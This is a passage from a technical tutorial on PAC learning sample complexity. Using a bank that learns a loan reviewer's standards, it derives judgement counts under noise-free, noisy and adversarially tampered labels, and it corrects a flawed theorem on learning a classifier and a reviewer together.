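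### Why the bounds are so far apart

The upper bound of 4,495 is more than a hundred times the lower bound of 41. Much of this gap comes from looseness in the proofs. The numerical solution of 1,728 is less than half the upper bound, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues write that they made no serious attempt to optimize the constant 32. The proof of the upper bound also overestimates the chance that a bad rule survives, because it adds up the probabilities for all patterns as if no two bad rules survived together.

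The upper bound grows like (d/ε)·log(1/ε) and the lower bound like d/ε, though, and part of this gap is real. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues cite a proof that, for every d, there are classes of rules for which some program fits every judgement but still needs the extra factor of log(1/ε). Such a program makes an unlucky choice among the rules that fit.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) identifies the classes where this can happen. The star number of a class is the size of the largest set of cases where some rule's verdict on any one case can be flipped, with the others unchanged, by switching to a rule in the class. If the star number is finite, the error of every program that fits all the judgements shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but if it is infinite, no such guarantee covers all of these programs. Linear rules on two or more features have an infinite star number,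 because when the cases lie on a sphere, a linear rule can fail any single one and pass the rest, however many there are.

### Removing the logarithm

Researchers eventually removed the logarithm by combining several rules. In 2015, Hans Simon analysed a program that fits rules to separate parts of the sample and combines their outputs by vote. Suppose the first rule is wrong throughout a region that has probability p, and the program fits a second rule to another m judgements. About pm of those judgements fall inside the region, and the second rule gets all of them right. It must therefore be fairly accurate there, so the two rules are rarely wrong together. Simon's bound replaced the logarithm with a function that grows extremely slowly.

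Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it completely. His program divides the sample recursively into heavily overlapping parts, so that each rule can use much more of the data. The number of judgements it needs is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

which matches the lower bounds up to a constant factor.

Later work found simpler programs with the same guarantee, including bagging (*Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, 2022). Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced two decades before Hanneke's result, fits each rule to a random resample of the data. Hanneke's program takes a vote among about n^0.79 rules, or nearly 800 for a sample of 4,500, while bagging needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of n/δ (*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, 2026).

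Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that three voters are enough. The program splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits one rule to each, and predicts whatever at least two of the rules predict. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

10^7 · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

In the running example, this formula requires 1.26 billion judgements. It improves on the 1989 formula only when log₂(13/ε) exceeds about 2 million, which no practical error target will reach. The program needs far fewer judgements. The vote is wrong only where at least two rules are wrong, so its error is at most half the sum of their three errors. The vote therefore meets the target of 0.1 if each rule has an error of at most 0.067, which the 1989 formula guarantees with 7,304 judgements per block, or 21,912 in all.

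*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) adds a randomized vote of five, whose average error is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best possible. None of these results gives the bank a smaller number for its budget, so the best guarantee here for that purpose is still the one for a single linear rule that fits all 1,728 judgements.

Voting also usually gives the bank a rule that it can't describe with one set of weights, because a majority of three linear rules is usually not linear. Learning theorists call a program improper if it may return a rule from outside the class. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) points out that Hanneke's program is improper. According to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), the bound with the logarithm is the best possible general bound for programs that must return a rule from the class.

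### When no rule fits perfectly

These counts assume that some rule in the class matches every judgement. If none does, even the best rule sometimes disagrees with the reviewer, so the program has to compare error rates instead of rejecting a rule after a single disagreement.

For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality gives an explicit count. Suppose every rule's error on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. The program picks the rule with the lowest sample error, so the true error of this rule is at most ε/2 above the sample error of the best rule in the class. That in turn is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true error, so the learned rule is within ε of the best. By Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of ε/2, the chance that some rule's sample error is further off is at most 2|H|·exp(−nε²/2). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

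n ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

For the conjunctions, the count rises from 185 to 3,833, and halving ε now quadruples it.

The square comes from the size of random fluctuations. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 7 percent of cases and another is wrong on 8 percent. In 100 judgements, we expect 7 and 8 mistakes, but each number typically varies by 2 or 3, so the worse rule will often look better. In 10,000 judgements, we expect 700 and 800, and each number typically varies by only about 26. With n judgements, the expected difference grows in proportion to n, but the fluctuations grow only in proportion to √n. To detect a difference of ε, the bank needs εn to be larger than some multiple of √n, so n has to be of order 1/ε².

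When a rule makes almost no mistakes, there is little to fluctuate. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an inequality that covers both situations. For a single rule fixed in advance, with true error p and sample error p̂, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·ln(1/δ)/n.

If the rule makes no mistakes on the sample, the square root disappears. With δ = 0.01, the inequality limits the true error to 0.9 percent after 1,000 judgements and 0.23 percent after 4,000, so four times the data cuts the margin to a quarter. If the rule is wrong on 7 percent of the sample, the margin above 7 percent is 3.5 percentage points after 1,000 judgements and 1.5 points after 4,000.

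For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the agnostic count is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that empirical risk minimization reaches this order without an extra logarithm. This order is the right one when the best rule in the class has a substantial error.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, worked out what happens between this case and the realizable one. If L* is the lowest error of any rule in the class, the error of their program exceeds L* by at most a constant times

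√(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

An earlier lower bound has the same form, so no program can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Solving for n gives a count of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) · (L*/ε² + 1/ε).

The term with ε² is larger than the other only when L* is greater than ε. A bank whose best linear rule is wrong on 7 percent of cases, and which allows an excess error of 10 percent, therefore needs about as many judgements as in the realizable case, up to constants. If it reduced the allowed excess to 1 percent, the ε² term would be seven times the other. The constant in the theorem is 2 × 10^8, so here too the formula shows how the count grows but not how many judgements to collect. Ordinary empirical risk minimization achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors.

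The lower count may not apply even when the reviewer always marks the same case the same way. If the reviewer's rule lies outside the class, its disagreements with the best rule in the class can look like noise. Ben-David and colleagues study this situation. The count depends on the diameter of the class, K, which is the largest number of cases on which two of its rules disagree. If the diameter is infinite, as for linear rules on numerical features, the count can still grow like 1/ε².

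If K is finite, the program can memorize the reviewer's mark for every case it has seen and use a rule from the class only for the rest. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the number of judgements then grows like K^(1/3)/ε, for a fixed VC dimension and up to logarithmic factors. For conjunctions over 20 features, K is 1,048,575, because the rule that requires every feature and the rule that requires none disagree on all but one of the 2^20 combinations. The cube root of K is about 102, so memorizing reduces the number of judgements only for error targets of a few percent or less.

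### Counts for several targets

The table shows how many judgements each bound requires for different targets.

| | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 | ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 | ε = 0.01, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for all the classes below | 42 | 63 | 88 | 456 |
| Conjunctions over 20 features | 185 | 208 | 370 | 1,847 |
| Boxes on 4 features | 535 | 719 | 1,070 | 5,348 |
| Linear rules on 7 features, numerical solution | 1,728 | 1,804 | 3,822 | 23,280 |
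| Linear rules on 7 features, 1989 formula | 4,495 | 4,495 | 10,269 | 66,204 |
| Conjunctions, if no rule fits perfectly | 3,833 | 4,293 | 15,330 | 383,226 |

In the last row, ε is the allowed excess over the best conjunction's error. The 1989 formula gives the same count for both values of δ because its larger term does not contain δ. All the counts assume that the reviewer's marks are right. They are worst-case bounds, so learning programs may need fewer judgements in practice.

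### Choosing the class before seeing the labels

The proofs add up the chances of failure over every rule the program could have returned. This only works if the bank fixes the class of rules before it looks at the judgements. Suppose it records 100 yes/no features, studies the reviewer's judgements, and then picks the 20 features that seem to matter. The program then searches only 2^20 conjunctions, but other judgements would have led the bank to pick other features. The class therefore has to include every conjunction of up to 20 of the 100 features, or about 7 × 10^20 rules, which raises the number of judgements needed from 185 to 527.

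The bank can still consider several classes if it lists them in advance. Ten lists of 20 features each give at most ten times as many conjunctions, which adds only 23 judgements. The bank can also choose the features by asking the reviewer how they decide or by collecting a small pilot sample. The pilot judgements don't count towards the 185, because the bank has already used them to choose the class.

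If the bank expects a short rule, it can build this preference into the guarantee. It gives each rule a weight in advance, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and the proof then uses δ times the rule's weight in place of δ/|H|. A rule h that fits all the judgements has an error of at most ε if

n ≥ (ln(1/weight(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For example, the bank could divide the total weight equally among the 21 possible lengths of a conjunction, from 0 to 20 features, then divide each length's share equally among the conjunctions of that length. There are 1,140 conjunctions of three features, so each gets a weight of 1/23,940. If one of them fits, 147 judgements are enough, but the number for a conjunction of ten features rises to 198. The program also has to look for the shortest rule that fits, whereas the elimination method from the start of the running example returns the longest. With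 20 features, a computer can try every conjunction in order of length.

A bank that isn't sure its class contains the reviewer's rule could start with the 185 judgements for conjunctions. If no conjunction fits all of them, either the class is too small or some of the marks are wrong. The bank should then add features and draw a new sample, or plan for the 3,833 judgements that the agnostic bound requires.

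## Adding judgements for wrong and inconsistent labels

A reviewer who reads hundreds of applications will sometimes click the wrong button or judge the same case differently on different days. The elimination method for conjunctions removes every feature missing from any case the reviewer passed, so a single bad decision passed by accident can make it remove a feature that the reviewer's real rule requires. When 10 percent of the marks are wrong, a sample of 185 contains about 18 mistakes, and almost certainly no conjunction fits all of it. The bank can still learn the reviewer's rule by collecting more judgements, and how many more it needs depends on how often the mistakes occur and what causes them.

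### What counts as noise

A recorded judgement is noisy if it is the opposite of the one the acceptability function A gives, and the noise rate η is the probability of this. Slips and changes of mind are noise, but a steady bias is part of A. For example, A includes the rule of a reviewer who always fails approvals for applicants from one district. If the bank objects to that rule, more judgements from the same reviewer won't help, because they only reproduce it more precisely.

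When a reviewer wavers on a case, we can define A as the verdict they would give more often, so the chance of a wrong mark on that case is at most one half.

Verdicts can also look random because the reviewer has information that the program lacks. Suppose some applicants attach a letter explaining a missed payment, but the program's inputs don't include the letters. Among denied applicants with a missed payment, the reviewer passes 70 percent of the denials and fails the 30 percent where the letter is convincing. The program gets identical cases with different marks, as if the reviewer's rule were "pass the denial" and 30 percent of the marks were wrong. It can learn the more common verdict, but it will still be wrong about 30 percent of these applicants, however many judgements it gets. The bank can only fix this by adding what the letters contain to the program's inputs.

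### Random flips

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of random mistakes. Cases come from the distribution D as before. Each recorded mark disagrees with A with probability η, independently of the case and of all other marks. The noise rate η must be below one half, because at one half the marks carry no information about A.

The goal is still a rule with a small error measured against A, not against the recorded marks. To see what the marks reveal about this error, consider the two ways a rule h can disagree with a mark:

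- h is wrong and the mark is right, which has probability error(h)·(1 − η).
- h is right and the mark is wrong, which has probability (1 − error(h))·η.

Adding these gives

noisy disagreement(h) = η + (1 − 2η)·error(h).

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a rule with a lower error also has a lower expected disagreement with the marks. The noise therefore doesn't change the ranking of the rules, and empirical risk minimization is still aimed at the rule with the lowest error. Diochnos points out that this is true even if no rule in the class matches A.

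Noise makes the differences between rules smaller. With η = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20 percent of the marks and a rule with an error of 0.1 disagrees with 26 percent, so the gap to detect is 6 percentage points instead of 10. For a rule with error ε, the gap is s = ε(1 − 2η).

Angluin and Laird used this gap to bound the number of judgements for a finite class that contains A. The proof, in the form Diochnos gives it, is the earlier one for the agnostic bound with s in place of ε. On average, A disagrees with a share η of the marks, and every bad rule (one with an error above ε) disagrees with more than η + s. If every rule's disagreement on the sample is within s/2 of its expected value, the program can't choose a bad rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

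n ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The count rises with η, so a bank that knows only an upper limit on the noise rate can use that limit instead.

### A smaller count

Without noise, this formula gives 3,833 judgements for the conjunctions, although 185 are enough. The proof gives too high a number for two reasons. First, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation as a rule that is wrong half the time would have, even though A never disagrees with a mark when the marks contain no errors. Second, it estimates each rule's disagreement separately, even though a wrong mark counts against both A and a bad rule when they make the same prediction, and so can't change which one looks better.

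We can get a smaller count by comparing a bad rule h with A only on the cases where they differ. Suppose the sample contains k such cases. Each mark on them supports A with probability 1 − η and h with probability η, so the program can prefer h only if at least half of these k marks are wrong. By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on such probabilities, the chance of this is at most (2√(η(1 − η)))^k. Each judgement falls on one of these cases with probability greater than ε. Averaging over k, the chance that h looks at least as good as A is at most

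(1 − ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))^n ≤ exp(−εn(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

Adding this up over the rules in the class, as before, shows that it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

Without noise, this is the formula that gave 185. As η approaches one half, the denominator approaches ε(1 − 2η)²/2, so the number of judgements still grows like 1/(1 − 2η)². But halving ε now doubles the count instead of quadrupling it. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already found a bound with this better dependence on ε.

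The table gives both counts for the conjunctions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Noise rate η | Gap to detect, ε(1 − 2η) | Angluin and Laird's bound | Comparing rules only where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 3,833 | 185 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 5,988 | 462 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 10,646 | 924 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 23,952 | 2,213 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 95,807 | 9,141 |

A bank that is confident its class contains A can use the last column. If the flips are random, the larger numbers guarantee an error within 0.1 of the best conjunction's, even if A is not a conjunction.

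For an infinite class of VC dimension d, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that empirical risk minimization needs a number of judgements of order

d / (ε(1 − 2η)²),

up to logarithmic factors. No program can do much better. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²) that applies even to a quantum computer that receives its examples as quantum states. Such a computer could measure each state to get an ordinary noisy judgement, so the bound covers ordinary programs too. These results don't give the bank an explicit number for linear rules, but they show how the number grows. For example, going from η = 0.1 to η = 0.3 multiplies it by about four.

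Without noise, Hanneke's program removes the factor log(1/ε). *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) shows that no program can remove it for many common classes, including linear rules and boxes, when the noise rate stays above some fixed positive level.

The argument compares the information a program needs with the information each judgement provides. Suppose we divide a range of scores into k stretches and each stretch into 1/(4ε) short pieces, and the reviewer passes exactly one piece per stretch. Finding those pieces takes about k·log(1/ε) bits. Without noise, a judgement provides about ε·log(1/ε) bits on average, because passes are rare and each one reveals a lot. The logarithms cancel when we divide the first quantity by the second to get the number of judgements needed. With noise, most recorded passes are mistakes when ε is small, and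 a judgement provides only about ε(1 − 2η)² bits. The logarithm no longer cancels, so the number of judgements needed gains a factor of log(1/ε).

### Finding the best rule

Noise also makes the search for a rule harder. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, so probably no program can do it quickly for every sample when there are many features. With 20 features, a computer can still try every conjunction.

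For longer lists of features, the elimination method can handle wrong labels by using statistics instead of single cases. For each feature, the program calculates what share of the cases lacking it were recorded as passes. If A requires the feature, A fails all of these cases, so the recorded share is only η, the rate of wrong labels. If A passes a share q of them, the recorded share rises to η + (1 − 2η)q. The program removes the features whose share is clearly above η. Features that are almost never missing can stay in the rule, since they hardly affect its predictions.

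For linear rules, a fast program may need more judgements than a slow one. Ilias Diakonikolas, Jelena Diakonikolas and colleagues study the case where every example lies at least a distance γ from the boundary between pass and fail. About 1/(γ²ε) noisy judgements are enough to learn the rule if running time doesn't matter, but their fast program uses about 1/(γ²ε²). They also prove lower bounds for two broad families of algorithms, which suggest that the number of judgements must grow with 1/ε² for any fast program.

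### Mistakes that depend on the case

A reviewer is more likely to waver on a borderline application than on a clear one. Massart noise allows for this by giving each case x its own noise rate η(x), up to a limit η_max below one half. Each case on which a rule h is wrong then adds 1 − 2η(x), weighted by the case's probability, to h's expected disagreement. A bad rule's expected disagreement therefore exceeds A's by at least ε(1 − 2η_max). Both columns of the table still apply if the bank uses η_max as the noise rate.

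The ranking of the other rules can change, though. Suppose one rule is wrong on 8 percent of cases, all clear and free of noise, while another is wrong on 12 percent, all borderline with a noise rate of 0.4. The first rule's mistakes add 8 percentage points to its disagreement, and the second rule's add only 2.4. If A is not in the class, the program may therefore choose the rule with the larger error.

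*Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) summarizes Massart and Nédélec's result for infinite classes under this kind of noise. The general bound on the excess error improves once the noise rates stay further from one half than about √(d/n), and the excess error then shrinks roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For linear rules on 7 features and 1,000 judgements, √(d/n) is about 0.09. Massart and Nédélec's own paper, *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, also proves lower bounds, which in some cases match the upper bounds up to a constant.

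An average noise rate below one half may not be enough if the bank wants to predict something other than the reviewer's more common verdict, such as the verdict they would give after reading carefully. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, both of which the correct rule passes. The first kind makes up 10 percent of cases, and its marks are wrong 60 percent of the time. Marks on the second kind are wrong 48 percent of the time. The average noise rate is therefore 49.2 percent, which is also how often the correct rule disagrees with the marks. A rule that fails the first kind and passes the second disagrees with 47.2 percent of the marks, so the program chooses it instead. More judgements make the program more likely to choose the wrong rule.

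The bank can sometimes correct for this if it knows which way the reviewer tends to err. Suppose a hurried reviewer passes 60 percent of the decisions they would fail on a careful reading, but fails only 10 percent of those they would pass. Diochnos notes that models with separate rates for the two kinds of mistake typically require only that the rates sum to less than 1, so one rate can exceed one half, as it does here.

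Ordinary empirical risk minimization fails here because the reviewer passes most bad decisions. The program can correct for this by counting each disagreement with a recorded fail three times. For a bad decision, the average weighted error is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for predicting "pass" and 0.6 for predicting "fail". For a good decision, it is 0.9 for predicting "fail" and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for predicting "pass". The correct prediction now has the lower error in both cases. If the wrong-pass rate is a and the wrong-fail rate is b, any weight between a/(1 − a) and (1 − b)/b works, and such a weight exists exactly when a + b is below 1. For this reviewer, the range is 1.5 to 9, so the bank needs only a rough idea of the two rates.

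### Tampering

The noise described so far increases the number of judgements needed but doesn't limit how accurate the learned rule can become. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this with several models in which an adversary decides how to corrupt the data. In those models, the noise rate essentially sets a minimum error for every program. Whether such a minimum exists depends on what the adversary controls.

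If chance decides which marks an adversary can change, there is no minimum. Suppose the reviewer is distracted on a random 20 percent of cases, and the marks on those cases can be right or wrong in any pattern, even one designed to mislead the program. Diochnos presents a theorem by Robert Sloan that Angluin and Laird's bound still applies with η = 0.2. To prove it, we start from a sample in which all the distracted marks are wrong and then correct some of them. Each correction removes one disagreement from A and at most one from any other rule, so if A had the fewest disagreements before, it still does. The smaller count also applies, since it requires only that wrong marks are no more frequent than random flips at rate η would make them.

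Runs of mistakes, such as those from a reviewer's bad afternoon, also do little harm if the cases arrive in random order. The smaller count still applies if η is at least the share of wrong marks in the whole sample.

An adversary who can choose which marks to flip can make the program learn a wrong rule by changing a small share of them. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 judgements concern self-employed applicants, and somebody with access to the records flips 51 of those 100 marks. A rule that reverses the reviewer's verdict for all self-employed applicants now agrees with 51 of the 100 marks, while A agrees with 49. If the class contains both rules, the program picks the reversed one. Flipping 5.1 percent of all the marks has then led to a rule that is wrong on about 10 percent of new cases. Diochnos proves that, for rules that depend only on how many features are a yes, an adversary who can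 flip slightly more than ε/2 of the marks can force an error of at least ε, given a large enough sample.

An adversary might also insert invented applications. In the malicious noise model, each example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary chooses both the case and its mark. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no program can then guarantee an error below ε if η is at least

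ε / (1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1, this is 1/11, or about 9.1 percent.

Diochnos's proof uses two rules that agree on a common case and disagree on a rare one, which occurs with probability ε. With probability η, the adversary gets to choose the example and submits the rare case with the opposite of the reviewer's mark. The rare case then appears with the right mark with probability (1 − η)ε and with the wrong mark with probability η. When η = ε/(1 + ε), these probabilities are equal and the data look the same whichever rule the reviewer follows, so the program cannot learn what to predict on the rare case from any number of examples.

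Learning is possible just below this limit, but it takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a program needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance between η and the limit. For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 1,600 at η = 0.08 and about 130,000 at η = 0.09. These figures leave out an unspecified constant factor.

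A program can tolerate more tampering if it makes some of its predictions at random. When the rare case appears equally often with both marks, the program can randomly predict "pass" half the time. It is then wrong on the rare case half the time whichever rule is correct, so its error is ε/2 instead of possibly ε. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that random predictions raise the limit on malicious noise to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 16.7 percent for ε = 0.1.

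Until recently, getting close to this higher limit for every class required a sample larger than the number of possible cases. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes a program that does so with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. The paper also gives the lowest possible error for other kinds of tampering. In the table, η is the share of examples that the adversary can corrupt. The last two columns show how large η can be before an error of 0.1 becomes unreachable.

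| What the adversary can do | Lowest error, fixed predictions | Lowest error, random predictions | Limit for error 0.1, fixed | Limit for error 0.1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace whole examples at random positions | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Choose which examples to replace | 2η | 3η/2 | 5% | 6.7% |
| Choose which marks to flip | 2η | η | 5% | 10% |

These errors are limits that a program approaches as the sample grows. To get within a margin m of them, Blanc's programs need on the order of d/m² examples when the adversary can replace whole examples, and d/m⁴, up to logarithmic factors, when the adversary can only flip marks. If the adversary chooses which examples to replace but the program is given the distribution of cases, the lowest error falls from 3η/2 to η.

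A bank may not want a program that gives different predictions for the same application. Blanc shows that if no single case makes up a noticeable share of the distribution, the program can make the random choice once for each case and keep it, with almost the same error. Applications described by several precise numbers rarely repeat, so a bank that uses such features can often do this.

### Estimating the noise rate from repeated judgements

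To use any of these counts, the bank needs an estimate of η. One way to get it is to have the reviewer judge some cases twice. (Whether repeated judgements are also worth buying as training data is a separate question about the budget.) If the mistakes are independent, the two marks differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

r = 2η(1 − η).

Solving for η gives η = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. If 32 percent of the pairs differ, then η is 0.2.

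The estimate is imprecise unless the bank collects many pairs. With 100 pairs, a true disagreement rate of 32 percent will typically be measured as between 23 and 41 percent, which implies a noise rate between about 0.13 and 0.29. The problem is worse at high noise rates. When the disagreement rate r rises from 42 to 48 percent, the noise rate η rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the smaller count for the conjunctions increases from 2,213 to 9,141.

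The method underestimates the noise when mistakes repeat. If η is 0.2 but the reviewer remembers half of the cases and repeats the earlier mark on them, only 16 percent of the pairs differ, and the formula gives a noise rate of 0.09. The bank would then collect 426 judgements instead of the 924 it needs. If the reviewer misreads a confusing form the same way every time, the mistake doesn't show up in the pairs. The effect of the explanatory letters doesn't show up either, because the reviewer reads the same letter twice and reaches the same verdict. Using a second reviewer avoids the memory problem, but differences between the two people's standards then also count as noise.

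A noise rate that varies by case has a similar effect. If half the cases are clear and the other half have a noise rate of 0.4, 24 percent of pairs differ and the formula gives 0.14. That is below both the average noise rate, 0.2, and the rate the bank needs for a guarantee under Massart noise, 0.4. To detect this variation, the bank can calculate the disagreement rate separately for cases that look clear and cases that look borderline.

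### Estimating the noise rate from the best rule

The other method needs no repeated judgements. A rule that matches A perfectly has an expected disagreement of η, and no other rule has a lower one. If the class contains A, the lowest disagreement of any rule in the class on a large sample therefore estimates η. With 3,833 judgements, the probability is at least 0.99 that every conjunction's disagreement is within 0.05 of its expected value. If the best conjunction disagrees with 20 percent of these marks, the bank can conclude that η is at most 0.25. At that noise rate, the smaller count is 1,379, so the bank already has enough judgements to learn from.

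Angluin and Laird turned this idea into a procedure that works even if the bank knows only that η is below one half. It tries the upper limits 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half each time and drawing a larger sample. It stops when the best rule's disagreement is clearly below the current limit. In the version Diochnos gives, the first round for the conjunctions uses 636 judgements and stops if the best rule disagrees with less than 12.5 percent of them. If η is 0.2, the procedure will normally continue to the second round, which uses 2,631 judgements and stops if the disagreement is below 31.25 percent. The procedure then returns 3/8. This limit is safe but loose, and it raises the smaller count from 924 to 5,816.

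If the class doesn't contain A, the best rule's errors raise the estimate of η. Suppose η is 0.2 and the best linear rule has an error of 0.07. By the identity for random flips, the rule's expected disagreement with the judgements is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.242. The bank would overestimate the noise and might collect more judgements than it needs, without noticing that its class is too small.

Making the same mistake repeatedly can also lower the estimate of η. If the reviewer misreads every application with income in a foreign currency, and some rule in the class can express that pattern, the program learns the misreading as part of the reviewer's standards. The marks then fit the learned rule well, so the estimate doesn't count these mistakes.

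Comparing the two estimates can help the bank find the cause of a poor fit. If the noise rate estimated from pairs of judgements is 20 percent but the best rule disagrees with 24.2 percent of the marks, random slips don't explain the difference. The class of rules may be too small, or the reviewer may be using a fact that the features leave out. Neither estimate reveals mistakes that the reviewer always repeats and the program can learn. To find those, the bank needs a check that doesn't depend on the same reading of the same file, such as having a second reviewer go back to the original documents.

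## Dividing the error allowance when the classifier must be learned too

The bank can see the classifier's output for every application it wants to check, so it only has to learn the reviewer's standards. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, might receive a file of past loan decisions but have no way to run the classifier on other applications. To predict how often the classifier and a reviewer will agree on future applicants, the regulator could learn both the classifier g and the reviewer's intrinsic label f. Telukunta and Nadendla give a sample size for this in Theorem 1 of their 2022 paper. The theorem is wrong as stated, but we can correct it.

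### The theorem

The learner draws applications at random and receives the classifier's output and the reviewer's judgement for each. When there are only two possible outputs, the output and judgement together also reveal f(x). The learner uses the sample to produce f̂, an estimate of f, and ĝ, an estimate of g. The goal is to conclude that f and g are within ε of each other, with failure probability at most δ.

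The theorem divides both allowances into three shares. Learning f gets ε_f and δ_f, learning g gets ε_g and δ_g, and comparing f̂ with ĝ gets ε_c and δ_c. Let N_f and N_g be the PAC sample sizes for learning f and g with these shares. Each application in the sample helps to learn both rules, so the required sample is the larger of the two sizes, not their sum. The learner can also choose the split that makes it smallest:

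n ≥ min over all splits of max(N_f(ε_f, δ_f), N_g(ε_g, δ_g)).

The proof starts from the triangle inequality. For any application x,

dist(g(x), f(x)) ≤ dist(g(x), ĝ(x)) + dist(ĝ(x), f̂(x)) + dist(f̂(x), f(x)).

If the distances on the right are below ε_g, ε_c and ε_f, and these shares add up to at most ε, then g(x) and f(x) are less than ε apart.

### Where the proof fails

The proof now needs a lower bound on the probability that f and g are close. Telukunta and Nadendla instead bound it above by the sum of the probabilities that the three distances are small. Even this upper bound doesn't follow from the triangle inequality. Suppose the classifier and the reviewer both give an applicant a 5, but ĝ gives an 8 and f̂ gives a 2. Then f and g agree exactly, although all three distances are large.

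They then require the three probabilities of success to add up to more than 1 − δ, which is the same as requiring

δ_g + δ_f + δ_c < 2 + δ.

With δ = 0.01, three failure probabilities of 0.6 meet this condition because they sum to 1.8, but they don't guarantee that the three required properties ever hold together. Suppose there are ten equally likely samples. The learned classifier ĝ is accurate on samples 1 to 4, f̂ is accurate on samples 5 to 8, and the two learned rules are close to each other on samples 1, 2, 9 and 10. Each property holds with probability 0.4, but no sample has all three. This could happen even if the reviewer disagreed with every decision the classifier made. If the three properties were independent, they would all hold only 6.4 percent of the time, far below the promised 99 percent.

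The union bound gives the correct condition. The probability that at least one of the three conditions fails is at most δ_g + δ_f + δ_c, so all three hold with probability at least 1 − δ if

δ_g + δ_f + δ_c ≤ δ.

The theorem divides the allowances into smaller shares, so it also needs the standard definition of PAC learnability, which covers every ε and δ. The paper's wording requires only that some ε and δ exist. Under that wording, a program known to reach an error of 0.4 may never reach 0.045, however many examples it gets.

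Telukunta and Nadendla also present their count as the minimum number of samples. Even with the correct condition, their proof shows only that this many are enough. Another method might determine whether f and g are close with fewer samples.

### A corrected statement

A PAC guarantee limits a learned rule's average error, so it can't ensure that f̂(x) is close to f(x) for every x. When the classifier has two possible outputs, we can restate the theorem in terms of dis(a, b), the share of applications on which rules a and b give different outputs. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the triangle inequality for such rates, which holds because whenever two rules disagree on an application, any third rule must disagree with at least one of them.

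The comparison between f̂ and ĝ also needs a different interpretation. If the reviewer would fail 30 percent of the classifier's decisions, no sample can make accurate versions of f and g agree 99 percent of the time. But f̂ and ĝ are both programs, so the learner can run them on new applications and measure how often they disagree, without any more judgements. The share ε_c can then be the margin of error of this measurement. This gives a usable result:

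Suppose dis(f, f̂) ≤ ε_f with probability at least 1 − δ_f, dis(g, ĝ) ≤ ε_g with probability at least 1 − δ_g, and the measured disagreement between f̂ and ĝ is within ε_c of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ_c. If ε_f + ε_g + ε_c ≤ ε and δ_f + δ_g + δ_c ≤ δ, then the measured disagreement is within ε of dis(f, g) with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Counts for the running example

The VC dimension and the noise rate appear only when we replace N_f and N_g in the theorem with bounds for particular classes of rules and particular kinds of mistakes.

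For the running example, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. We can give the comparison small shares, ε_c = 0.01 and δ_c = 0.001, because it uses only unjudged applications. By Hoeffding's inequality, 38,005 are enough. Splitting the rest equally leaves each learned rule an error allowance of 0.045 and a failure probability of 0.0045.

Suppose that f and g are both conjunctions over 20 yes/no features of the application, which approve an applicant when every listed feature is a yes. The bound for a finite class gives

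(13.86 + 5.40) / 0.045 ≈ 428.1,

so 429 judged applications are enough to learn both rules. Three failure probabilities of 0.6 would have given 320, so the correct condition costs 109 more judgements.

If 20 percent of the judgements are wrong at random, learning f takes five times as many examples for the same error. The classifier's outputs are still recorded correctly, so N_g stays the same. An equal split of the error would require 2,141 judgements, but giving f a larger share reduces the number needed. With ε_f = 0.075 and ε_g = 0.015, both sample sizes are 1,285.

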